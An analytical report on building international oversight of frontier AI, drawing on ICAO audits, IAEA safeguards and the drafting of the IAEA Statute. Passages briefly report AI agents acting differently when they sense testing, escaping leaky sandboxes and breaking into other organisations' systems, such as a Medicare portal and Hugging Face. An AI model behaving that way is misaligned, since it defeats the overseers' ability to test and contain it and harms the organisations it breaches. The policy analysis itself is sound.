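The audits have found that staffing is a common weakness. States scored only 63% for qualified technical personnel, according to ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*. A country can copy another's aviation law in a few months, but it needs longer to train inspectors, and airlines may then hire them away. ICAO postponed ten audit activities in that period because states asked it to, although it had tried to discourage this. It also has few experts of its own. ICAO (2025) listed 27 auditors for airworthiness and 14 for accident investigation, and the same person can appear under more than one heading.

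An ICAO audit can have consequences even though ICAO can't punish anyone, as happened with Thailand. In 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. The American FAA, which has assessed foreign aviation authorities since 1992, downgraded Thailand that December, so Thai airlines couldn't start new services to the United States. Thailand had already replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, which then recertified the airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the higher rating until 2025.

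### How the IAEA inspects declared sites

The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude *safeguards agreements*, under which they declare their nuclear material and let the agency check the declaration. Inspectors compare the site's records with their own measurements, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits.

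The main calculation resembles a shopkeeper's stocktaking. If B is the material at the start of a period, R is what the site received, S is what it shipped and E is what inspectors find at the end, the amount unaccounted for is

B + R − S − E.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 82 kg. The missing 8 kg is the amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for a bomb. But the gap could also come from measurement errors, which add up at a plant that handles a lot of material.

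This method works only for declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre they had visited regularly. In response, states negotiated the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and lets it visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it doesn't bind the others.

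Detection also doesn't guarantee a remedy. In 1992 inspectors' samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the next year the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which urged it to comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for. If an AI agency made the same exception for its most advanced members, it would miss most of what it was founded to examine. It would have to inspect the United States and China first, even though they are the two countries best able to refuse.

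### What carries over to AI

Some features of the two older systems suit AI better than others.

| Feature | Aviation or nuclear energy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators to audit | Nearly every state has an aviation authority | Many states have no equivalent, and the US government doesn't license models |
| Something to count | Nuclear material, by weight | Advanced chips, but not copies of a model |
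| Places to visit | Reactors, enrichment plants | Large data centres, although a copied model can run elsewhere |
| Identical units | Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate | One test can cover every exact copy that runs in the same set-up |
| Withdrawal after a fault | Regulators ground the aircraft | Feasible while only the developer runs the model, but not once it has published the weights |

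Nuclear accounting won't work for models, mainly because they can be copied. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so the accounts still balance. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the file and later confirm that a company was still running the version they had tested. But the fingerprint wouldn't show how many other copies existed, and even a trivial change to the file would produce a different fingerprint.

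Chips are easier to track because few companies make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use a noticeable amount of electricity. Inspectors could count chips to estimate how large a model someone was able to train. They would also need to know what the chips had computed to learn whether anyone had trained such a model, and companies guard that information closely.

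A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas uranium's enrichment level does not depend on whether an inspector is present. In the Network's joint exercise, some agents seemed to notice that their tools were fake. Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, a clean result does not rule out misbehaviour. If it misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a model that misbehaves in 0.3% of runs, or about 3,000 times in a million, has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs.

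An inspector could honestly certify that a company had run particular tests and obtained particular results. That would be useful, but much weaker than certifying that the model was safe. Inspectors could more easily check precautions, such as whether the test environment had a working internet connection or whether anyone was reading the logs.

### Academic designs since 2023

Researchers were designing such bodies before governments founded any. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues described four kinds. A commission would build expert agreement about the technology's opportunities and risks. A governance organisation would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership between governments and companies would widen access to advanced AI, and a safety project would give leading researchers the models and computing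 power they needed. Ho and colleagues recognised that some of these aims conflict, since widening access to powerful models can also make dangerous ones more available.

Governments have since built parts of this plan. The UN's scientific panel does much of what the commission was meant to do, WAICO has adopted the aim of wider access, and the Network writes guidance that could become standards, but none of the three monitors compliance.

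*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states or other territories with their own laws, and leave each one to regulate its companies. Certified members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

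The design resembles ICAO's, with the trade ban written in from the start. It needs far fewer inspectors than an AI version of the IAEA and keeps foreign officials away from companies' secrets. It would be hard to enforce against the largest members. Japan and South Korea could turn away Thai flights with little harm to themselves. But if the United States lost its certificate, other members would have to give up goods made with American AI, and many would probably look for a reason not to. The threat would work best against medium-sized countries that want chips and export markets.

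Later research has focused on verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Several methods together would be harder to evade than one, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

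Other researchers would go further and forbid the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. They acknowledge that such an agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities and the American lead, that verification could leak secrets, and that authoritarian governments might gain some new opportunities, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse. People who doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would be so dangerous, have much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

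### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which he had launched with Norway's prime minister. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Other leaders could still endorse the text.

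It contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

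The wording commits nobody to much. The demand for "mandatory" testing is addressed to companies, but no company can make a test mandatory for its competitors, so governments would have to pass laws. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into laboratories or only helping members to check one another. Convening states means only calling a meeting. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the proposal's text does not ask for IAEA-style inspections or for penalties.

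It doesn't give any thresholds either. Founders would have to choose both the thresholds and how to measure against them, since institutes in the Network's pilot scored the same model differently.

Even without the absent powers, the signatories have some testing expertise, because they include leaders from five of the Network's ten members. Among the signatories, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have also signed up to WAICO, which suggests that joining a Chinese-led body hasn't stopped countries from supporting other arrangements. The signatories could agree to buy only models that had passed certain tests, and most developers would want to sell to a market that included the EU. But the two governments with authority over most leading developers could still refuse inspections at home.

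Working through the UN's existing bodies would be slow. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that these bodies have little chance of gaining stronger powers before their review, although any member state can propose a new resolution sooner.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists released an open letter about *containment*, which means limiting what an AI system can reach and do outside the environment its operators intended. The letter had 463 signatures from 34 countries by the time dpa-AFX published *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

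The scientists recommended that organisations adopt strong containment immediately and, as an initial default, *air-gap* models capable of hacking (cut them off from outside networks). They also wanted an international body to standardise safer ways of giving such models internet access. Developers would report security incidents involving containment failures to this body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

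These recommendations fit together fairly well. An air-gapped agent can't look anything up or work with a customer's online systems, so companies would have a commercial reason to help write a standard that let them reconnect it. But the three recommendations don't provide for inspectors who might notice if a company claimed that a model was air-gapped when an engineer had left a connection open.

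The registry might also miss some important incidents. If OpenAI had intentionally given internet access to the agent that breached the Medicare portal, the company could argue that containment had not failed. A duty to report any unauthorised access would cover such cases.

Companies would be more reluctant to report if they expected publication, but the word "eventually" allows a compromise, such as delaying publication for six months or until the developer has fixed the weakness.

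Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the letter, compared the registry to the way the whole aviation industry learns from accidents. He added that countries can report incidents together without adopting the same regulations, the news site Arab48 reported. That would make the registry much easier to set up than the standards body. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that international action on detecting and sharing incidents may be achievable.

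Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" with broader powers. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, it would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models, and include a way to report incidents. Solomon discussed the idea with the other G7 countries in September, but it remains a proposal.

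### Whether the incidents are just bad engineering

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the recent incidents "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did what people had asked, and the *sandboxes* (closed environments) meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

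The scientists partly agree. Their letter called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Walsh also thought that basic measures, such as isolating the test environment and giving agents fewer permissions, would have prevented some of the incidents.

LeCun's diagnosis is a good argument against treating a sandbox failure as proof that AI will escape human control, but a weaker one against common standards, because most safety standards exist to prevent avoidable failures such as the TWA crash of 1974. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, draws the same conclusion in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. She objects to calling software reckless when the company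 that built and contained it was at fault, so she wants duties to test models and report incidents, and liability for foreseeable harm.

Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Google, Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. One badly designed sandbox might be a matter for one company's managers, but incidents at several companies suggest that competition is leading them to spend too little on containment, or that they are all making mistakes they could learn about from one another.

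The two sides differ more sharply over future models. If good engineering can contain any model, national cybersecurity rules and a shared list of past mistakes may be enough. If models learn to find flaws in the sandbox faster than engineers can repair them, governments will also need limits on which models companies may connect to the internet, or perhaps train at all. The incidents of 2026 don't show which is the case, because so many of the sandboxes were poor.

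### Whether the EU's law is enough

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Reuters on 9 October that the EU's AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems. Less than three weeks earlier, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the leaders' call for governments to explore a new institution.

The two positions are compatible if the Act is meant to protect the European market and the institution would protect everyone else. Virkkunen herself had stressed the need for international cooperation in August, while noting that international companies take account of EU rules, according to *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026).

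The Act gives the Commission several powers that an international body would struggle to obtain. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers, along with guidance on how outsiders should evaluate the models (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, "The European Union Wants to Tighten Oversight of Artificial Intelligence"). She also warned that the models had become harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them now required highly skilled people and enough time.

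The Commission's leverage comes from developers' wish to sell in the EU market. A developer that uses a model only inside its laboratory in California has no European sales to lose, and several of the 2026 incidents began in internal tests. The Act also wouldn't have required OpenAI to warn Australia. Countries outside the EU probably benefit most from the law's side effects, such as safer products and published safety information.

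### The White House accord

The United States prefers to let companies supervise themselves. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Six days later, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check this again. An independent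 committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

The accord has advantages over a treaty. It took effect without a Senate vote, and it applies during training, when an international body would find it hardest to get access. It also makes a specific group of directors responsible for fixing what the auditors find. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

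The accord's main weakness is the outside audit. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the text doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, and that it contains no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It also doesn't specify a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests, and each could look for an auditor whose methods suited it. The companies have since agreed on dates for the audits, which makes the audits more likely to happen but doesn't make their results easier to compare.

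The accord also covers only those who signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Chinese developers are also outside the accord. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work or who would belong to it.

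An early dispute suggests that access will be difficult to secure even from companies that volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic joined a voluntary programme that let outside evaluators examine their laboratories. Only weeks later, by mid-October, they were trying to limit what evaluators could do with the information they gathered, according to a Reuters report described in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) ("A Warning from the Pioneers of AI"). Some limits are reasonable, but if a company can stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a serious flaw, the public has to rely on the company to disclose it.

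## How the terms are negotiated

The governments that negotiate an international body's charter decide whether it gets any of these powers. Most charters start as one sponsor's draft, which a small group rewrites before other governments see it. After several revisions, a conference or vote settles the text, and a preparatory commission gets the body ready to open.

### From a first draft to a working body

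The sponsor is usually the government that most wants the body. At the UN, diplomats call the first text a *zero draft* to make clear that nobody has agreed to it. Writing the first text gives the sponsor influence, because other governments tend to argue about the clauses it contains and may not think of the ones it leaves out.

A drafting group is small because ten delegates can discuss a sentence, while 190 can do little more than read out statements about it. But governments outside the group may resent a text they had no part in writing, so the group's members have to decide when to let others in.

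In later revisions, drafters put disputed words in square brackets. Suppose a draft AI charter contains the line "Members [shall] [should] report [serious] incidents". Some governments want a duty and others a recommendation, and they also disagree about whether to cover minor incidents. The brackets leave four possible rules. Negotiators often remove the brackets by trading, so a government that wants "shall" gets it by accepting "serious".

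Negotiators may make the final decision by consensus or by vote, and the voting rule can matter as much as the arguments. If the charter is a treaty, states then sign and ratify it. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission drafts a budget, finds offices and plans the first meeting, so the body can start work soon after the treaty enters into force.

### Two negotiations at once

Negotiators have to agree on a deal with other governments and also get it approved by whoever can block it at home, such as a parliament, a ministry or an industry. The American political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) called this a *two-level game* in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. He called the deals that would get approval at home a country's *win-set*. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

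Suppose American and British negotiators are drafting a treaty on how many working days the American institute may have access to a new American model before the British institute does. The Senate would accept 10 days or more, and Parliament would accept 20 or fewer, so any number from 10 to 20 would work. If the Senate's minimum rises to 18, only 18, 19 and 20 remain, all of which are good for the Americans. If it rises to 25, no deal is possible.

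A difficult legislature therefore makes agreement less likely but can strengthen a negotiator's position. The American can tell the British that twelve days would never get through the Senate, whereas a negotiator known to have wide discretion can't refuse so easily. Putnam took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. The tactic works only if the other side believes the claim. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies that Putnam co-edited, found that negotiators seldom deliberately restricted what they could agree to and rarely gained much when they did.

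A government can also break a deal without meaning to, because it misjudged what would pass at home. Putnam called this *involuntary defection*. In 1999, for example, the US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty, which the United States had signed three years earlier.

International pressure sometimes helps a government adopt a policy at home. Putnam's main case was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy but probably couldn't have got it adopted without the other country's promise. Officials who want mandatory AI testing could use an international commitment in the same way.

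The legal form of a charter partly determines whom its negotiators must satisfy at home. The heads of the Network's institutes, for example, did not have to satisfy a legislature.

### The IAEA Statute, 1953–1956

Declassified American records show in unusual detail how one charter came about. They give only the American side, and the officials who wrote them had reason to tell their superiors that the talks had gone well.

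President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA at the UN on 8 December 1953. Under his plan, the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and fissionable material to the agency, which would distribute it for uses such as medicine and electricity. He didn't explicitly mention safeguards, and he thought it an advantage that the plan could start without a worldwide inspection system.

The United States first negotiated over the IAEA with the Soviet Union alone. Before it would discuss an agency, Moscow wanted a promise never to use nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956). In the summer of 1954 Washington decided to go ahead without the Soviets if necessary. It turned to Britain and Canada, its closest nuclear partners, and then added France and four uranium producers (Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa).

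American officials also considered inviting Brazil and India, since the group had no Latin American member and hardly represented Asia or Africa. They decided against it at that point, partly because eight countries were already a lot for a drafting group. The United States, Britain and Canada did most of the early writing. To save time, they left the agency to settle some matters later, such as the location of its headquarters.

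On 22 August 1955 the eight sent their draft to all 84 members of the UN or its specialised agencies. They planned to collect comments, revise the text themselves and then invite others to join. At the General Assembly that autumn, many governments objected that this gave them too little say. The eight promised a full conference, and the United States invited Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union into the drafting group. It did so partly to keep the initiative, because Moscow had proposed its own meeting of experts.

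#### Seats on the board

The eight had argued most about the Board of Governors. They considered giving bigger contributors more votes, but experts advised that nobody could value the contributions reliably. They also considered permanent seats for Canada, France, Britain and the United States, but all eight wanted one. The proposal would also have left out countries whose nuclear programmes were still growing, and a permanent member might contribute little.

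The twelve countries met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956 and found the board's membership just as hard to agree on. The Americans wanted a small board, mainly of countries that supplied material or technical help. India and the Soviet Union wanted seats shared out by region, while the uranium producers wanted to protect their own seats. The meeting broke off in March for private talks, and eventually India proposed a formula that combined technical standing with geography.

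The Americans and eight other delegations accepted India's formula after adding two seats. One was for a supplier of technical assistance, which they expected to be a Western European country, and the other was an elected seat that would probably go to Latin America. India voted against the first seat because it thought Western Europe would have too many. The resulting board had 23 members, 13 designated and 10 elected.

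The head of the American delegation expected the United States to lose little by this apparently substantial concession. Wadsworth (1956), in *Report of the Chairman, United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*, told the Secretary of State that at least 13 members could be counted on to support the American position, and 12 votes were a majority. The same 13 would have been three short of the two-thirds needed for the budget, so the United States would still have had to persuade a few others to approve any spending.

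#### Inspections

The rules on inspection became stricter between 1955 and 1956. The draft of August 1955 allowed some inspection in general terms but didn't list it among the agency's functions. That winter the State and Defense Departments and the Atomic Energy Commission worked out the minimum controls they would require before supplying the agency with American material. In Putnam's terms, these three bodies were a domestic audience that narrowed the American win-set.

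Under the revised text, a country that wanted the agency's help had to accept safeguards. It had to account for its nuclear material, admit inspectors and give the agency a say over chemical reprocessing, which can extract plutonium from used fuel. The nuclear powers did not have to accept any inspection.

India wanted the agency's rights to come from separate agreements with each recipient instead of from the Statute. Wadsworth thought this would weaken the agency's bargaining power. India also opposed accounting for raw materials such as uranium, and a rule that could make countries hand over by-product material for safekeeping. The Soviet Union wanted a clause on respect for states' sovereign rights.

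The vote on most of the divisive clauses was nine to three, with Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union in the minority, but all twelve countries voted for the whole text on 18 April. The Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, suggested this final vote so that the group could announce a unanimous result. Four delegations recorded reservations, including Australia, which wanted clearer wording on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice.

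Wadsworth also refused to say how much nuclear material the United States would give. He wanted to keep that as a bargaining tool while India's objections to the safeguards were unresolved.

#### The conference

The sponsors invited 87 countries to a conference at UN headquarters, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a news report from June 1956. The conference opened on 20 September, and 82 countries took part. Approving the sponsors' draft unchanged required only a simple majority, but amending it required two-thirds. If all 82 countries voted, an amendment needed 55 votes and 28 countries could block it, so the twelve sponsors needed only 16 allies if they voted together.

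The American official Gerard Smith thought the rule had "paid off excellently". Smith (1956) recorded in *Observations on the IAEA Conference* that delegates voted on about sixty amendments and adopted half of them, all with American support. The United States and the Soviet Union both resisted changes to the board, the Americans to avoid delay and the Soviets to protect the places reserved for Poland and Czechoslovakia.

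The safeguards caused the sharpest dispute. Critics won one change, which removed the agency's power to approve each use of by-product material from projects it had helped. In exchange, countries had to deposit any of this material they didn't need for research or for reactors they had built or were building. Smith thought the board would have adopted that policy anyway. India also accepted control over raw materials, though it called this probationary.

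*Atoms for Peace*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that all the participating states supported the final text and that 70 signed it on 26 October 1956. The 18-member preparatory commission consisted of the twelve drafters and six countries that the conference elected. The commission chose the designated members of the first board, so the drafters kept some influence after the text was finished.

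Governments still had to answer to their legislatures. A week after the Washington meeting ended, a British MP asked what the draft committed Britain to, as Hansard (1956) records. In 1957 the US Senate approved the Statute on the understanding that the United States would leave the agency if members adopted an amendment the Senate rejected.

Smith doubted that such wide support meant much, because most countries expected to get reactors and fuel directly from a nuclear power, without dealing with a 23-member board. He noticed that few delegations had brought technical staff, and saw little sign that most speakers had studied the safeguards article carefully. He was largely right about the early years, when the agency had few facilities to inspect. Its inspections became important only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required most states to accept them. The long argument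 over the article proved useful then, because the agency already had a legal basis for inspectors.

### The talks behind resolution 79/325

UN negotiations on its AI panel and Global Dialogue began in January 2025, four months after member states agreed in principle to create both. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks as *co-facilitators*, who listen to delegations and write each new draft. Unlike the IAEA's sponsors, they worked with the whole UN membership from the start.

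The main changes were these:

| Subject | May and June 2025 | Fourth revision, 17 July | Adopted text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the panel | First revision: a 20-member committee, half of it elected by states. Second: the Secretary-General proposes a list, considering states' nominations | The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call with published criteria | The same, with no more than two members of one nationality |
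| Conflicts of interest | Second revision: disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Reporting to governments | First revision: twice a year to a new "Plenary on AI". Second: once a year to the Assembly | Up to twice a year to the Assembly | Up to twice a year to the Assembly |
| Military AI | Second revision: a passing reference to the "non-military domain" | Panel and Dialogue expressly limited to non-military AI | The same limit |
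| Political follow-up | Second revision: a chapter on AI in the UN's 2027 review of digital policy | Governments negotiate a declaration | Co-chairs consult governments on "common understandings" |

The biggest deletion was the Plenary on AI, a new body under the General Assembly that would have met twice a year. It was in the 15 May revision, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, but was gone by 4 June. The plenary would have elected ten members of the committee that appointed the panel, and the Secretary-General would have chosen the other ten. Removing the plenary and the committee made the arrangement cheaper and gave the Secretary-General much more control over who joined the panel.

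That control drew a complaint in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members. The American delegate objected that the UN had chosen them opaquely, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported. Guterres replied to such doubts by pointing to a review of the candidates by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own technology office, all of which belong to the UN system. A committee half elected by states might have addressed the complaint better, but it would also have let governments bargain over seats for their own candidates.

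Negotiators also disagreed about what should come after the Dialogue. Under the third revision, new co-facilitators would have led consultations on another AI resolution. The fourth replaced this with negotiations on a declaration, which CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes as the main change in that draft. In the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue only consult governments, which is much less than the July draft had offered those who wanted the Dialogue to lead to a negotiated document.

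The published drafts don't record who proposed each change, but statements made at the adoption give some clues. The EU said it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The stricter disclosure rule and the loss of the elected committee both fit that aim. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but hadn't given up its priorities, which included help with capacity building. The UN General Assembly's second revision mentioned capacity building in the Dialogue's agenda only as "capacity gaps". By the fourth revision, that item had grown from two words to 41 and mentioned high-performance computing.

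Both groups could therefore claim some success. This is weaker evidence than the IAEA records, because a government can take credit for a change that others wanted anyway.

The consensus of August 2025 was weak evidence of how committed each government was, because a government that dislikes a resolution can let it pass and object later. The United States did this when the Assembly appointed the panel.

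### The vote of November 2026

A year later, Russia reopened part of the 2025 bargain by proposing a resolution on "supporting the functioning" of the panel and the Dialogue, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member, approved it by 79 votes to 57. The UN announced the result on 25 November, though Russia's UN mission dates the vote to the 24th, the Russian site 72news reported. The UN press release listed 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russian officials counted 42.

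The 13-paragraph draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI, and calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from Russian state media.

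Much of the opposition was about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. The United States made a more substantive objection, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

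Russia had already changed the draft to meet some of these objections. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said critics had accused the sponsors of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the Dialogue co-chairs' summary and overemphasizing open-source technology. He said the sponsors had removed the most problematic passages, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) ("UN General Assembly Committee Approves Russian Draft Resolution on AI"). In his view, the remaining opponents didn't want the text to prioritize help for developing countries or express concern about concentrated control of AI.

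Both sides have a point. Developing countries have good reason to want a say in a technology they mostly import, and the draft gave them a text to vote for. But one of the draft's stated purposes was to have governments review the first year of the panel and the Dialogue. If governments did this every year, they would again be negotiating a text that resolution 79/325 leaves to the Dialogue's co-chairs.

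The vote didn't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of Russia. Brazil, India, China and Mexico voted in favour, though Mexico asked governments to respect the mandates they had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

The votes against the draft matter more for testing and incident sharing. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States opposed it, and they make up half of the Network. No resolution can make their institutes or companies share anything. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, but the result is unlikely to change much because the same countries vote there.

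### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November, the day before the committee voted, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with more than 250 participants. In his opening speech, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The hosts were more cautious in their closing call, asking member states only "to begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

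The framework would combine safety tests, standards and transparency rules. Independent evaluators would examine advanced models, and governments would report serious incidents across borders. Guterres spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, and didn't want one set of rules for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Comparable assessments and common terminology would be a sensible place to start, since the Network has already done some of that work for its own members.

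Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, described what a small country might want from such a framework. She said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted a right to switch off the AI systems her government buys. Neither demand needs a global treaty. Barbados could require an off switch in its purchase contracts, though a country with fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power unless others insist on the same terms.

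The call has no firm funding, and there is no evidence that Washington or Beijing has committed to it, as Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* ("The Greatest Transfer of Power in Human History") pointed out. Guterres has also proposed a fund for AI training and computing, with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing declaration named no donors. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the proposal will need another sponsor almost immediately.

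A one-year deadline leaves very little time for negotiation. The UN took eight months to negotiate a panel that can't test models and a meeting that can't make binding decisions. Independent oversight would raise harder questions, such as who may examine American and Chinese models. Governments could probably meet the deadline if they settled for common definitions and a voluntary reporting form.

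The main opportunities after the December vote are the second Global Dialogue in 2027 and the UN's review of its digital policy, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Guterres's deadline falls in November, so his successor could present a framework at the review. By then the co-chairs should also know which "common understandings" governments will accept.

### What each route gains and gives up

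China alone proposed WAICO and others signed up, which was a simpler route than any of these. There is no public series of drafts like the UN's, so outsiders can't tell which clauses China wrote and which other founders obtained. The equal votes may have been a concession, or China may have offered them from the start to attract members.

| Route | Time | Who shaped the text | Who took part in the result | What states committed to |
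|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Almost three years from speech to signature | Three countries, then eight, twelve and 82 | 70 signatories on the first day, including both superpowers | A treaty, with inspections for countries that took the agency's help |
| Resolution 79/325 | Eight months of talks | All UN members, through two co-facilitators | All UN members, by consensus | Hardly anything |
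| Russia's 2026 draft | One autumn session | Five sponsors, with changes after objections | 79 in favour, without the main Western governments | Nothing binding |
| WAICO | About a year from proposal to signature | Mainly China, as far as outsiders can tell | 29 signatories on the first day and 38 by August 2026, none from the G7 | A treaty, with contributions but few other concrete duties |

The slowest route produced the strongest commitments, which fits Fearon's argument that governments bargain harder over deals they expect to keep. Four cases can't show that the extra time caused the difference. The IAEA could also offer something in return for inspections, because the United States controlled nuclear material that other countries wanted. At the end of the 1956 conference, the United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, though Smith heard no delegate comment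 on the offer.

A single sponsor can move quickly because it doesn't have to reconcile several drafts, and governments that dislike the result can stay away. This works for training and joint projects, but it would work badly for testing American models, because the body would need the consent of the United States, which could stay away. When the UN negotiates by consensus, every government is present and any that cares enough can object to a clause, so negotiators tend to remove duties until no government objects.

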